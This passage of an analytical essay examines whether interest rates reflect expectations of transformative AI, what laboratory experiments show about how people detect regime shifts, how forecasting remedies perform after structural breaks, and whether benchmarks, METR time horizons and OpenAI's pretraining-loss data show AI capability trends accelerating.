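Over longer periods the correction is much larger. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 30% annual growth for the next ten years. If it happens, people will be nearly 14 times as rich, and a bond's payment will hardly matter to them. In the other 90% of cases, the bond is worth as much as before. Its price therefore falls by only about 9%, which adds about one percentage point to a ten-year yield. A 10% chance of extinction within the decade has much the same effect, because the bond would then be worth nothing to anyone. The table extends the calculation, treating the payment as worthless in either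 outcome and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Chance that the payment becomes worthless before it arrives | Rise in 10-year real yield (points) | Rise in 30-year real yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

Chow and colleagues wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of zero to ten years. By this arithmetic, low rates rule out a typical investor who puts the chance of transformation within ten years at about 50%, but they are easily consistent with one who puts it at 5%.

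Using the formula also requires evidence that growth expectations move interest rates. Chow and colleagues compared long-term growth forecasts with real rates in up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates between 0.2 and 1. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the movement in rates. To avoid outliers, they excluded cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys. Applying the result to a 28-point jump in expected growth therefore extends a relation fitted to small changes into a regime nobody has observed, which is what Lucas warned against. The evidence on extinction risk is thinner still, though studies of individuals find effects in the expected direction. For example, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

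Chow and colleagues preferred bonds to the shares of AI companies for several reasons. Shares would be worthless after human extinction, so hopes for AI and fears of extinction move their prices in opposite directions. A government might nationalise a successful laboratory, and the winning company might not be listed on any exchange. Faster growth also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. If σ is below 1, this effect outweighs the extra profits and the average share price falls.

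### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields react to AI news. The 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

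Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group. To check whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation on thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability that random dates would produce a fall as large as the first group's was below 1% in windows of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 4% in windows of 30.

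The wider windows leave no quiet period in 2025 for comparison, because 16 of the 30 dates are in that year and every trading day in it is within 30 trading days of at least one date. Christensen and Rudebusch provide a useful check because they used windows of only three days around AI releases. They examined four estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. This rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the AI windows.

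The sign is probably real, and it is the opposite of what the formula predicts for good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi calculated what investors would have to believe to justify it in a simple model. With each release, they would have to lower either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the cuts to expected growth add up to 1.5 points, which is most of the growth a rich country normally expects. The cuts to the chance of an extreme outcome add up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

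### Faster growth with lower rates

The formula treats the whole economy as one person. In practice, the people who gain from AI may not be the ones who set the price of safe bonds. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), by Caleb Maresca, models this case. Most households in the model rely on wages they could lose to AI, so they save as a precaution, and the safe rate falls to almost zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. A year earlier, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had predicted higher rates. In that model, households compete for wealth now because the richest will control the most AI labour later, and one-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Theory alone can't settle whether precautionary saving or competition for wealth has the larger effect on rates.

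*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers growth expectations from companies' investment in AI instead of bond prices. It finds expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk. The risk-free interest rate in the model rises by only half a percentage point, because the risk makes people want safe assets. If the model is right, low interest rates are compatible with expectations of rapid growth.

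Government finances are another possible explanation. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether markets were lowering their growth forecasts. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so yields could fall on good news. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern around the releases in the price of insurance against an American default, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Daniel Björkegren's companion result, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), is that yields fell around the release of models that companies kept private and rose around the release of models that anyone could download. This fits unequal gains better, since private models presumably concentrate the profits, although other differences between the two groups could also explain it.

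Even American central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who raised his estimate of the long-run rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

### Yields and shares after the autumn of 2026

The ten-year real yield on American inflation-linked bonds was 1.72% on 27 February 2026, its low for the first half of the year (*10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, 2026). By early December it had risen to 2.95% (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). Its long-run average is 0.99% (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026).

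AI shares fell sharply over the same autumn. *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), a Chinese market report from 金融界, describes a worldwide stock sell-off. If investors had simply stopped believing in AI-driven growth, real yields should also have fallen under the formula. Instead they rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). 金融界 points to central banks that seemed more willing to raise rates, and to worries that expensive finance would slow the building of data centres. Higher rates lower share prices whatever investors think of the technology, so the sell-off is poor evidence that they changed their minds about AI.

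Real yields have risen about 1.2 percentage points since February. If expectations of extinction or abundance caused the entire rise, it would correspond to an extra chance of about 12% that one or the other happens within ten years. Monetary policy and government borrowing surely account for some of the rise, which would lower the estimate. Caution among savers could be hiding some of the effect, which would raise it.

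### When the valuation changes the outcome

Share prices also affect how much companies build. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, works out a case in which investors are too optimistic and the economy changes permanently anyway. AI equipment does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger share as they get richer. In the model, the interest rate they eventually require is

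ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is their wealth and θ measures how much they like having it. With ρ at 5%, the rate falls to 2.5% when θW reaches 1. A rich economy can therefore sustain a huge stock of equipment that a poorer one would find too expensive to hold. The model has two resting points, one with little capital and one with a lot, and investors who start from the first and forecast correctly will stay there.

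Over-optimism can move the economy from the low-capital state to the high-capital state. Investors overestimate returns, share prices rise, and companies add equipment faster. Each year's results then disappoint a little, and investors revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule until prices have fallen back. If enough equipment is in place by that time, the economy continues to the high-capital state, where wages are higher even though workers receive a smaller share of income. The investors who paid for the boom bear the loss. If disappointment comes too soon, the economy returns to the low-capital state. Caballero doesn't estimate how much capital is enough, so we can't use the model to judge whether the 2026 sell-off came too early.

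This makes share prices harder to use as forecasts, because a price can be wrong about profits and still help to bring about the new regime. Hyperinflation is a closer comparison here than for forecasts of AI in general, since expectations alter the outcome in both cases. But unlike people in a hyperinflation, whose expectations are met, the investors in Caballero's model never earn the returns they expect. The interest rate in the model rises during the boom and falls only afterwards. That fits the higher real yields of 2026 better than the falls in yields around AI model releases, unless bondholders were already anticipating the fall in rates after the boom.

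### From low rates to disbelief

Chow and colleagues argued that the low rates of 2023 meant either that transformative AI was far off or that markets were inefficient. A small probability that it arrives soon is a version of the first explanation, and the table shows how little that would move yields. Market inefficiency is a more plausible explanation for AI than it was for the peso, because the bets pay off differently. A trader who sold pesos forward collected dollars on the day of the devaluation and could spend them. A trader who expects transformative AI can borrow at a fixed long-term rate and gain when rates rise. But if rates rise only when transformative AI arrives, the trader will be either dead or so rich that the gain hardly matters. The bet is worth making only if other investors change their minds well beforehand, and until then it may lose money every year. Few professional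 investors could hold such a position for a decade.

Investors may also be slow to learn. The bond buyers of 1984 misjudged a change in monetary policy for years, and the currency traders whom Lewis studied took nearly two years to recognise a shift in the demand for money, even with monthly data on a familiar quantity. But if slow learners had followed the formula, yields would still have risen a little with each piece of good news about AI. Instead, yields fell around the releases from 2022 to 2025. Slow learning doesn't explain that, and neither do small probabilities or the difficulty of betting. The most likely fault is in the formula, which leaves out who gains from AI and how much people save for fear that they won't gain.

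## Laboratory experiments and forecasting contests across breaks

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the process that generates the data, knows exactly when it changes, and can compare people's forecasts with the best possible ones. Researchers can't do this with bond yields, which reflect fear and caution as well as beliefs about growth.

### Judging whether a process has switched

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) had a computer draw coloured balls for students at the University of Chicago. Every series began with a red urn, which held mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer had a fixed chance q of switching to a blue urn, which had the proportions reversed, and staying there. The students could see q and the proportions throughout. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

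If p is the correct probability before a draw, and a blue ball is d times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one, then after a blue ball

odds of a switch = d × (p + q(1 − p)) / ((1 − p)(1 − q))

After a red ball, the formula divides by d instead of multiplying.

In an unstable process with clear signals, where q is 20% and the blue urn is 90% blue, d is 9. If the first ball is blue, the odds of a switch are 9 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. In a stable process with noisy signals, where q is 2% and the blue urn is 60% blue, d is 1.5. One blue ball then gives a probability of only 3%, and it takes seven in a row to pass 50%. Someone who answers "30%" after one blue ball in both cases reacts far too little in the first and far too much in the second. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people attend to the signal and give too little weight to the process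 that produced it.

In their first experiment, 40 students reacted too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of q and d. The typical blue ball should have raised students' estimates by 16 points but raised them by only 8. The shortfall in points was largest where signals were clearest and switches most likely. There, students moved their estimates by 12 points instead of 23. Where signals were least clear and switches least likely, they moved them by 2 points instead of 6, a shortfall at least as large in proportion.

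The other two experiments are better evidence. In one, Massey and Wu chose sequences from different processes that implied nearly the same probability of a switch. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones imply a 41% chance of a switch if the process is stable and its signals are noisy, as does red, red, blue, red, blue, red if the process is unstable and its signals are clear. Students tended to give higher estimates when the balls seemed to suggest a switch than when the process made one likely. In the last experiment, 50 students earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. On average, they waited until the probability was 90% with the most unstable process and the clearest signals, but changed at 11% with the most stable process and the noisiest signals.

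In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found that practice improved people's ability to detect change on average, but hardly at all in some of the 12 environments tested. The improvement depended largely on how consistent the feedback was.

If the pattern carries over to AI, people will be slow to accept a break in a smooth, precisely measured series and quick to see one in jumpy benchmark scores.

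### Hyperinflation in the laboratory

Marimon and Sunder (1993), in *Indeterminacy of Equilibria in a Hyperinflationary World*, built small economies in which the two theories of expectations predict different outcomes. In each period, some players were "young" and received more goods than they would when "old". They could sell some of these goods for money to spend in the next period. The experimenters, acting as the government, printed money to buy a fixed quantity of goods.

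QuantEcon's *Experiments* gives the numbers for one session, in which the young received six units each, the old received one, and the government bought one unit per young player. Write inflation as the factor by which prices rise in a period, so that 2 means they double. If players foresee prices perfectly,

next factor = 5 − 6 / current factor

Inflation is constant when prices rise by a factor of 2 or 3 each period, which is 100% or 200% inflation. If the factor starts at 2.1, it goes to 2.14, 2.2, 2.27 and on towards 3. Players who extrapolate push the factor down instead. Suppose they expect a steady 150%. A young player then holds money worth 1.75 units, the government prints enough to buy one unit, and prices rise by a factor of 1.75/0.75, or 2.33, which is 133% inflation. Players lower their expectations, and inflation falls until it reaches 100%.

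In the laboratory, inflation settled close to the lower rate or somewhat below it, and never approached the higher one. Since 100% is also a rational-expectations outcome, where the players ended up is consistent with rational expectations, but the result suggests that they got there by learning from past prices. According to Duffy's (1998) survey, *Monetary Theory in the Laboratory*, the adaptive rule Cagan used fitted many of the sessions reasonably well, though no single rule fitted them all.

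In later experiments, the same pair told players in advance that the government would cut its purchases or its rate of printing money. Rational players who believed the announcement would have changed their forecasts at once, which is the benchmark in *Targeting inflation expectations*. The actual players hardly reacted, and inflation drifted down only when the policy changed. In Austria in 1922, by contrast, the crown steadied on news of negotiations. Perhaps people with their savings at stake follow the news more closely than students playing a game.

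In experiments where players only make forecasts and a computer does the rest, players give a lot of weight to the central bank's published inflation projections. But in laboratory economies stuck in a deep slump, announcing a higher inflation target did not raise expected inflation. Negative interest rates did, because they raised spending and then prices, and players extrapolated from those increases.

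Players can also miss the end of an acceleration even when they know when it is coming. Denise Hazlett and Kathy Kernen told their players how much the government would buy in every period. Its purchases rose for ten periods and then stayed constant. In one session that Duffy describes, inflation kept climbing after purchases levelled off and reached 20,841% in period 16, a period before the currency collapsed. The currency collapsed in two of the three sessions with inexperienced players. When experienced players returned to the same game, inflation stayed near the low rate.

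In *Inflation and Expectations in Experimental Markets*, Daniels and Plott (1987) ran laboratory markets in which inflation stopped without warning. Each market had four buyers and four sellers, and the experimenters raised everyone's values and costs so that the equilibrium price grew 15% a period. In some markets they also paid a prize for the best forecast of the next average price. While the inflation lasted, 24 of the 32 forecasters passed a test for rational expectations, and the adaptive rule failed. When prices stopped rising after 11 or 12 periods, the forecasts overshot.

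Daniels and Plott rejected an adaptive rule for the price level. Someone who applied the same rule to the growth rate would have forecast 15% every time and passed their test. The forecasters' good record may therefore have come from extending a steady trend, which works only until the trend ends.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on language models. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 models through an experiment on asset prices designed for people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset that pays 3 a period when the interest rate is 5%, and

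price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The asset is worth 60, but if all six agents forecast 100, the price will be about 98, so their bad forecast turns out to be nearly right. Some advanced models settled on 60, while others produced bubbles like those of human players. When Saxena and colleagues mixed the models, some advanced ones that had priced the asset correctly when grouped with copies of themselves began to follow the trend because the others did. Following the trend could raise their profits, but it also made prices less stable. The dividend and interest rate never changed, so the experiment did not test whether any model would detect a break.

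*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) has the same limit, because the process generating its data also stayed fixed. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, predicted the next value of a random series nearly as well as possible, but their longer-range forecasts had biases like those of people.

Two other studies include a change of regime. Shi (2025), in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, simulated a household that learns by trial and error, then raised the growth of the money supply from zero to 1% a day. Inflation settled at 1% when the household experimented a lot, and at around 1.5% when it experimented little. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026) used language models to help find past shifts in the market for American government bonds. A standard statistical test found 62% of the 26 shifts from the data alone, and the combined method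 found all of them. The study tested detection in hindsight, when people had presumably already written about the shifts.

### Simple rules against models of inflation

Economists have also held contests between forecasting methods on real data. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian compared forecasts from the Phillips curve with the naive rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. No version of the Phillips curve had beaten the naive rule over the previous fifteen years.

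James Stock and Mark Watson explained why in 2007. Like Muth, they split inflation into a lasting part and a temporary part, but they let the typical size of each part change over time. The best λ in the adaptive rule was about 0.7 for 1960–83 and about 0.35 for 1984–2004, when lasting changes were much smaller. At 0.35, the latest four quarters get a little over 80% of the weight, so the naive rule's average of those quarters comes close to the best forecast. At 0.7, the latest quarter alone gets 70%, and a four-quarter average responds too slowly. The naive rule had no clear advantage in the 1970s. Its advantage was specific to the later regime, in which forecast errors were smaller but simple rules were harder to beat.

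### When the right model loses

Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that a model can be exactly right before a break and still lose afterwards to a forecast that repeats the latest figure. Suppose inflation is normally 2%, half of any deviation carries over to the next period, and random shocks have a standard deviation of one point. The correct model is then

next inflation = 1 + 0.5 × current inflation

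Now the normal level moves to 10%, so the true constant is 5 instead of 1. Ignoring random shocks, inflation goes from 2% to 6%, 8%, 9% and 9.5%. After 6%, the old model predicts 4%, and after 8% it predicts 5%. It is four points too low every time because its forecasts still assume a return to 2%. Someone who always predicts the last figure is too low by two points, then one, then half a point.

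Each of the usual remedies loosens the model's hold on that 2%:

- Forecast changes instead of levels. A model of the change in inflation contains no normal level to return to. The simplest version predicts no change, so it repeats the last figure.
- Correct for the last error, which econometricians call an intercept correction. The old model predicted 2% and the outcome was 6%, so the forecaster adds four points to its next forecast of 4% and gets 8%.
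- Estimate from a shorter window. If the forecaster re-estimates the constant from the last four periods only, this amounts to adding the average of the model's last four errors.
- Average several forecasts, here the old model's and the last figure.

The table shows how far each forecast falls short after the break, excluding random shocks. The last column shows the root-mean-square error in quiet times, when the old model is correct.

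| Forecast | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Typical error with no break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Last figure | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Old model plus its last error | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Old model, four-period window | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Average of old model and last figure | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.04 |

Adding the last error to the next forecast is the fastest remedy, but it makes quiet-time errors 41% larger, the biggest increase of the three, because it carries every random shock forward. Averaging adds only 4%, but the average never fully recovers, since half of it still comes from a model that is four points too low. The window adds 12%, which is a low estimate because a forecaster who also re-estimated the 0.5 from four observations would add much more noise.

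None of the remedies helps in period 1. If the 6% reading came from a one-time shock, the old model's next forecast of 4% is right and the corrected forecast of 8% is four percentage points too high.

Whether the correction is worth using depends on how often breaks come. It adds one unit of squared error in each quiet period and removes 15 in each period after the break, for as long as people would have kept using the old model. If they would have kept it for ten periods, the correction reduces total squared error when breaks of this size come more often than about once in 150 periods. For inflation, a forecaster can at least look up how often such breaks have happened.

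### Borrowing an old regime

US inflation in 2021 shows the limits of these remedies. Consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.9% that year. Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.9% over the year's rounds, and the Federal Reserve's projections averaged 3.8%, even though both groups of forecasters could use new data as the year went on. Correcting for the last error would not have helped anyone forecasting in December 2020, because the break had not yet happened.

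In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) instead borrowed errors from an earlier regime. A simple statistical model fitted to the whole history predicted inflation of about 3.5% for 2021. When he added the model's errors from 1978 and 1979, the forecast rose to 6.83%. He argues that a forecaster could have chosen the 1970s as the comparison in real time, because by December 2020 supply chains were under record pressure, commodity prices were rising and monetary policy was loose.

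That is a reasonable case for taking the analogy seriously, but he made it after the event. A correction of more than three points would have caused a large forecast error in any of the calm years before 2021, and the exercise leaves out the times when a similar analogy would have raised a false alarm.

His survey evidence has a similar weakness. In February 2021, Americans over 60, who remembered the 1970s, expected inflation of 4%, while those under 40 expected 3%. But the older group had also expected about half a percentage point more before 2020, when inflation was low, so part of their success in 2021 came from a general tendency to forecast high inflation. He got a similar gap by asking Claude and ChatGPT to answer as an experienced economist and as a young one. The models may have learned about 2021 in training, so only the difference between the two answers is informative, and it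 does not show that either persona can forecast.

### Breaks without a precedent

Massey and Wu's students knew how likely a switch was and what was in the second urn, whereas forecasters of automated AI research have to guess both how likely a regime change is and what the new regime would look like. A contest on inflation data cannot help them, because it ranks methods by their average performance over the breaks that happened to occur in the sample.

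Steady acceleration is harder to insure against than the break in the example above, where inflation settles at a new level. Suppose again that a growth rate rises by one point a month, but each monthly reading now has independent noise with a standard deviation of one point. A forecaster who projects the latest growth rate will be 12 points too low, on average, a year ahead.

A forecaster who extends the latest monthly increase for a year will be right on average, but the typical error is about 18 points because the forecast multiplies the noise in the latest reading by 13 and the noise in the one before it by 12. This forecast does worse than the projection that ignores the acceleration, and its error is just as large when there is no acceleration. Measuring the increase over six months cuts the typical error to under four points, but by then the acceleration has been going on for half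 a year.

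## Whether trends in AI capability have broken

The data series that track AI capability are much shorter than inflation series, which give economists hundreds of monthly readings to check for a regime change. Most AI series begin in 2022 or 2023 and gain a point only when a company releases a notable model, and the tests behind them become less useful as models learn to pass them. Even so, several have risen faster since 2024, and what happens next depends on the kind of acceleration.

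Suppose an index has been rising 8 points a year, and a year after some change it is 16 points higher. It may have jumped 8 points at once and then continued at its old pace. It may have settled into a steady pace of 16 points a year. Or its pace may have started at 8 points a year and steadily increased, gaining another 16 points a year each year. The table gives the total rise in each case.

| Years after the change | Old trend | One-off jump | New slope | Continuing acceleration |
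|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 96 |

A better training method that labs adopt once could produce the jump. AI systems that keep speeding up their own improvement would produce the pattern in the last column. A forecaster who has only the newest reading at the end of the first year cannot tell which of the two is happening.

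### Eight curves and four metrics

The most systematic test of these possibilities is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April. One of its four metrics is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score. The arithmetic behind such an index comes from exam statistics. Each model gets an ability and each question a difficulty, and in the simplest case

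chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability matches the difficulty succeeds half the time, a model one unit better succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units better 88%. The analyst picks the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, then rescales them. On the ECI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

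The second metric is the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third is an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics benchmarks. The fourth comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. One was a straight line, one allowed a single break at whatever date fitted best, and one used separate lines for reasoning models and all others. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, to work through a problem at length before answering. The other five curves bend upwards, and the most extreme reaches infinity at a finite date.

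A flexible curve will always fit the past better than a straight line, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024, measured the curve's error on the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated this until the data ran out. On three of the four metrics, the single straight line predicted clearly worse. The two separate lines did best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. This combines the second and third columns of the table. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the test does not rule out continuing acceleration.

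The exercise protects against overfitting but only partly against hindsight. Nobody forecasting in early 2024 would have listed "reasoning models" as a candidate, because the category did not exist yet. The label also covers several changes that came within months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little data to reveal a break. Epoch AI's other explanation, which matters more for forecasters, is that the three metrics that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works well on those tasks because a computer can check the answers, so a trend can break there without changing elsewhere.

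### Time horizons

METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing human experts on most of its software tasks and fitting a curve that relates a task's length to the model's chance of completing it. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

The seven-month doubling time that METR published in March 2025 depends on the starting date. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and got the three estimates in the table. The last column applies each estimate to Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model whose horizon METR estimated at 5.3 hours on the enlarged set.

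| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 90 hours |

The seven-month doubling trend underpredicted AI progress between February 2025 and February 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, so the trend implied 3.4 hours a year later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is 3.5 times the forecast, and the old trend would have taken about another year to reach it. The confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above the forecast.

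Cotra had made her own forecast that January, raising her median for the end of 2026 from somewhat under 20 hours to 24 because recent doublings looked faster. By early March she thought 24 hours was much too conservative. In terms of the adaptive rule, she had given the recent growth rate a fairly small λ.

All three forecasts in the table exceed what METR's tasks could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and guessed the times for the rest. Changing the set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same.

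The slope of the trend is still more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the differences between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had given the hardest tasks to the strongest people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

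A trend can also appear to bend because the measurement scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so a small improvement in that range greatly lengthens a model's time horizon. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models crossed the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so the scale probably explains some of the acceleration in that period.

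The easy stretch cannot explain the whole speedup, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025 and the time horizon still rose 5.3-fold between that model and Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is a doubling about every 113 days, slower than the 89-day doubling METR estimated for the period since 2024 but much faster than a 196-day doubling.

The main alternative to these exponentials is an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. METR rejects it because the data show no sign of slowing, and because a fit to the early part of an S-curve can put the ceiling almost anywhere. For example, if horizons follow a logistic S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, growth at a horizon of five hours is only 5% slower than at the start. The doubling time would have lengthened from, say, 131 days to 138, a smaller difference than METR got by changing its tasks. An S-curve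 that flattened at the level of Opus 4.5 was wrong within three months, but one with a distant ceiling is compatible with everything METR has measured and so is little help in predicting the next year.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

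Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own tasks and 41 times Google's. METR would expect a gap, since its tasks are self-contained and real work is messy, and even a large gap is compatible with the same growth rate. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Five months is a short time, but anyone who applies the benchmark trend to ordinary research work has to explain the slower growth.

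### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of one half.

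In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), argues that most of modern AI consists of harnessing what comes out of a simple process, training models to predict the next token, and that this process is the thing to track. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). At these losses, the typical probability given to the right token is 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

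Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to pretraining loss over time. The fitted loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year from then until November, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

The rival explanation is that OpenAI released a backlog of research improvements. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described its model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. A company that fixes its training problems, applies everything it has learned in the meantime and uses compute it could not use before would produce a sudden, steep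 drop in loss without any help from AI systems doing research. The rest of the curve fits this account, since the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

If gw is right that the slow years were as anomalous as the fast months, a forecaster should average over both, which gives a fall in loss of roughly 0.047 a year since late 2022. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the new rate, a year and a half at the average rate, and more than three years at the old rate.

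A third possibility is that the bend comes from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested this because the test text is code and recent models train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the losses of 19 publicly downloadable reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and found that the choice of text made little difference to how well loss predicted capability. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though Ivanov did not test OpenAI's own series. OpenAI also switched tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The switch could distort the early part of the curve, but it happened two years too early to cause a break in 2026.

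### What loss leaves out

Anthropic responded in December with its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the exchange, show how much this omission can matter. AECI is a capability index on a scale like the ECI's.

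| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss.

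Ivanov estimated that among downloadable models, the ECI rose by about 7 points a year when loss was held constant, compared with 13 points a year for the best of them overall. So pretraining accounts for about half of the trend in that group, and the same may hold for models that companies keep private. The ECI trend broke in 2024, when reinforcement learning took off and OpenAI's loss was hardly changing, while the loss trend broke in 2026.

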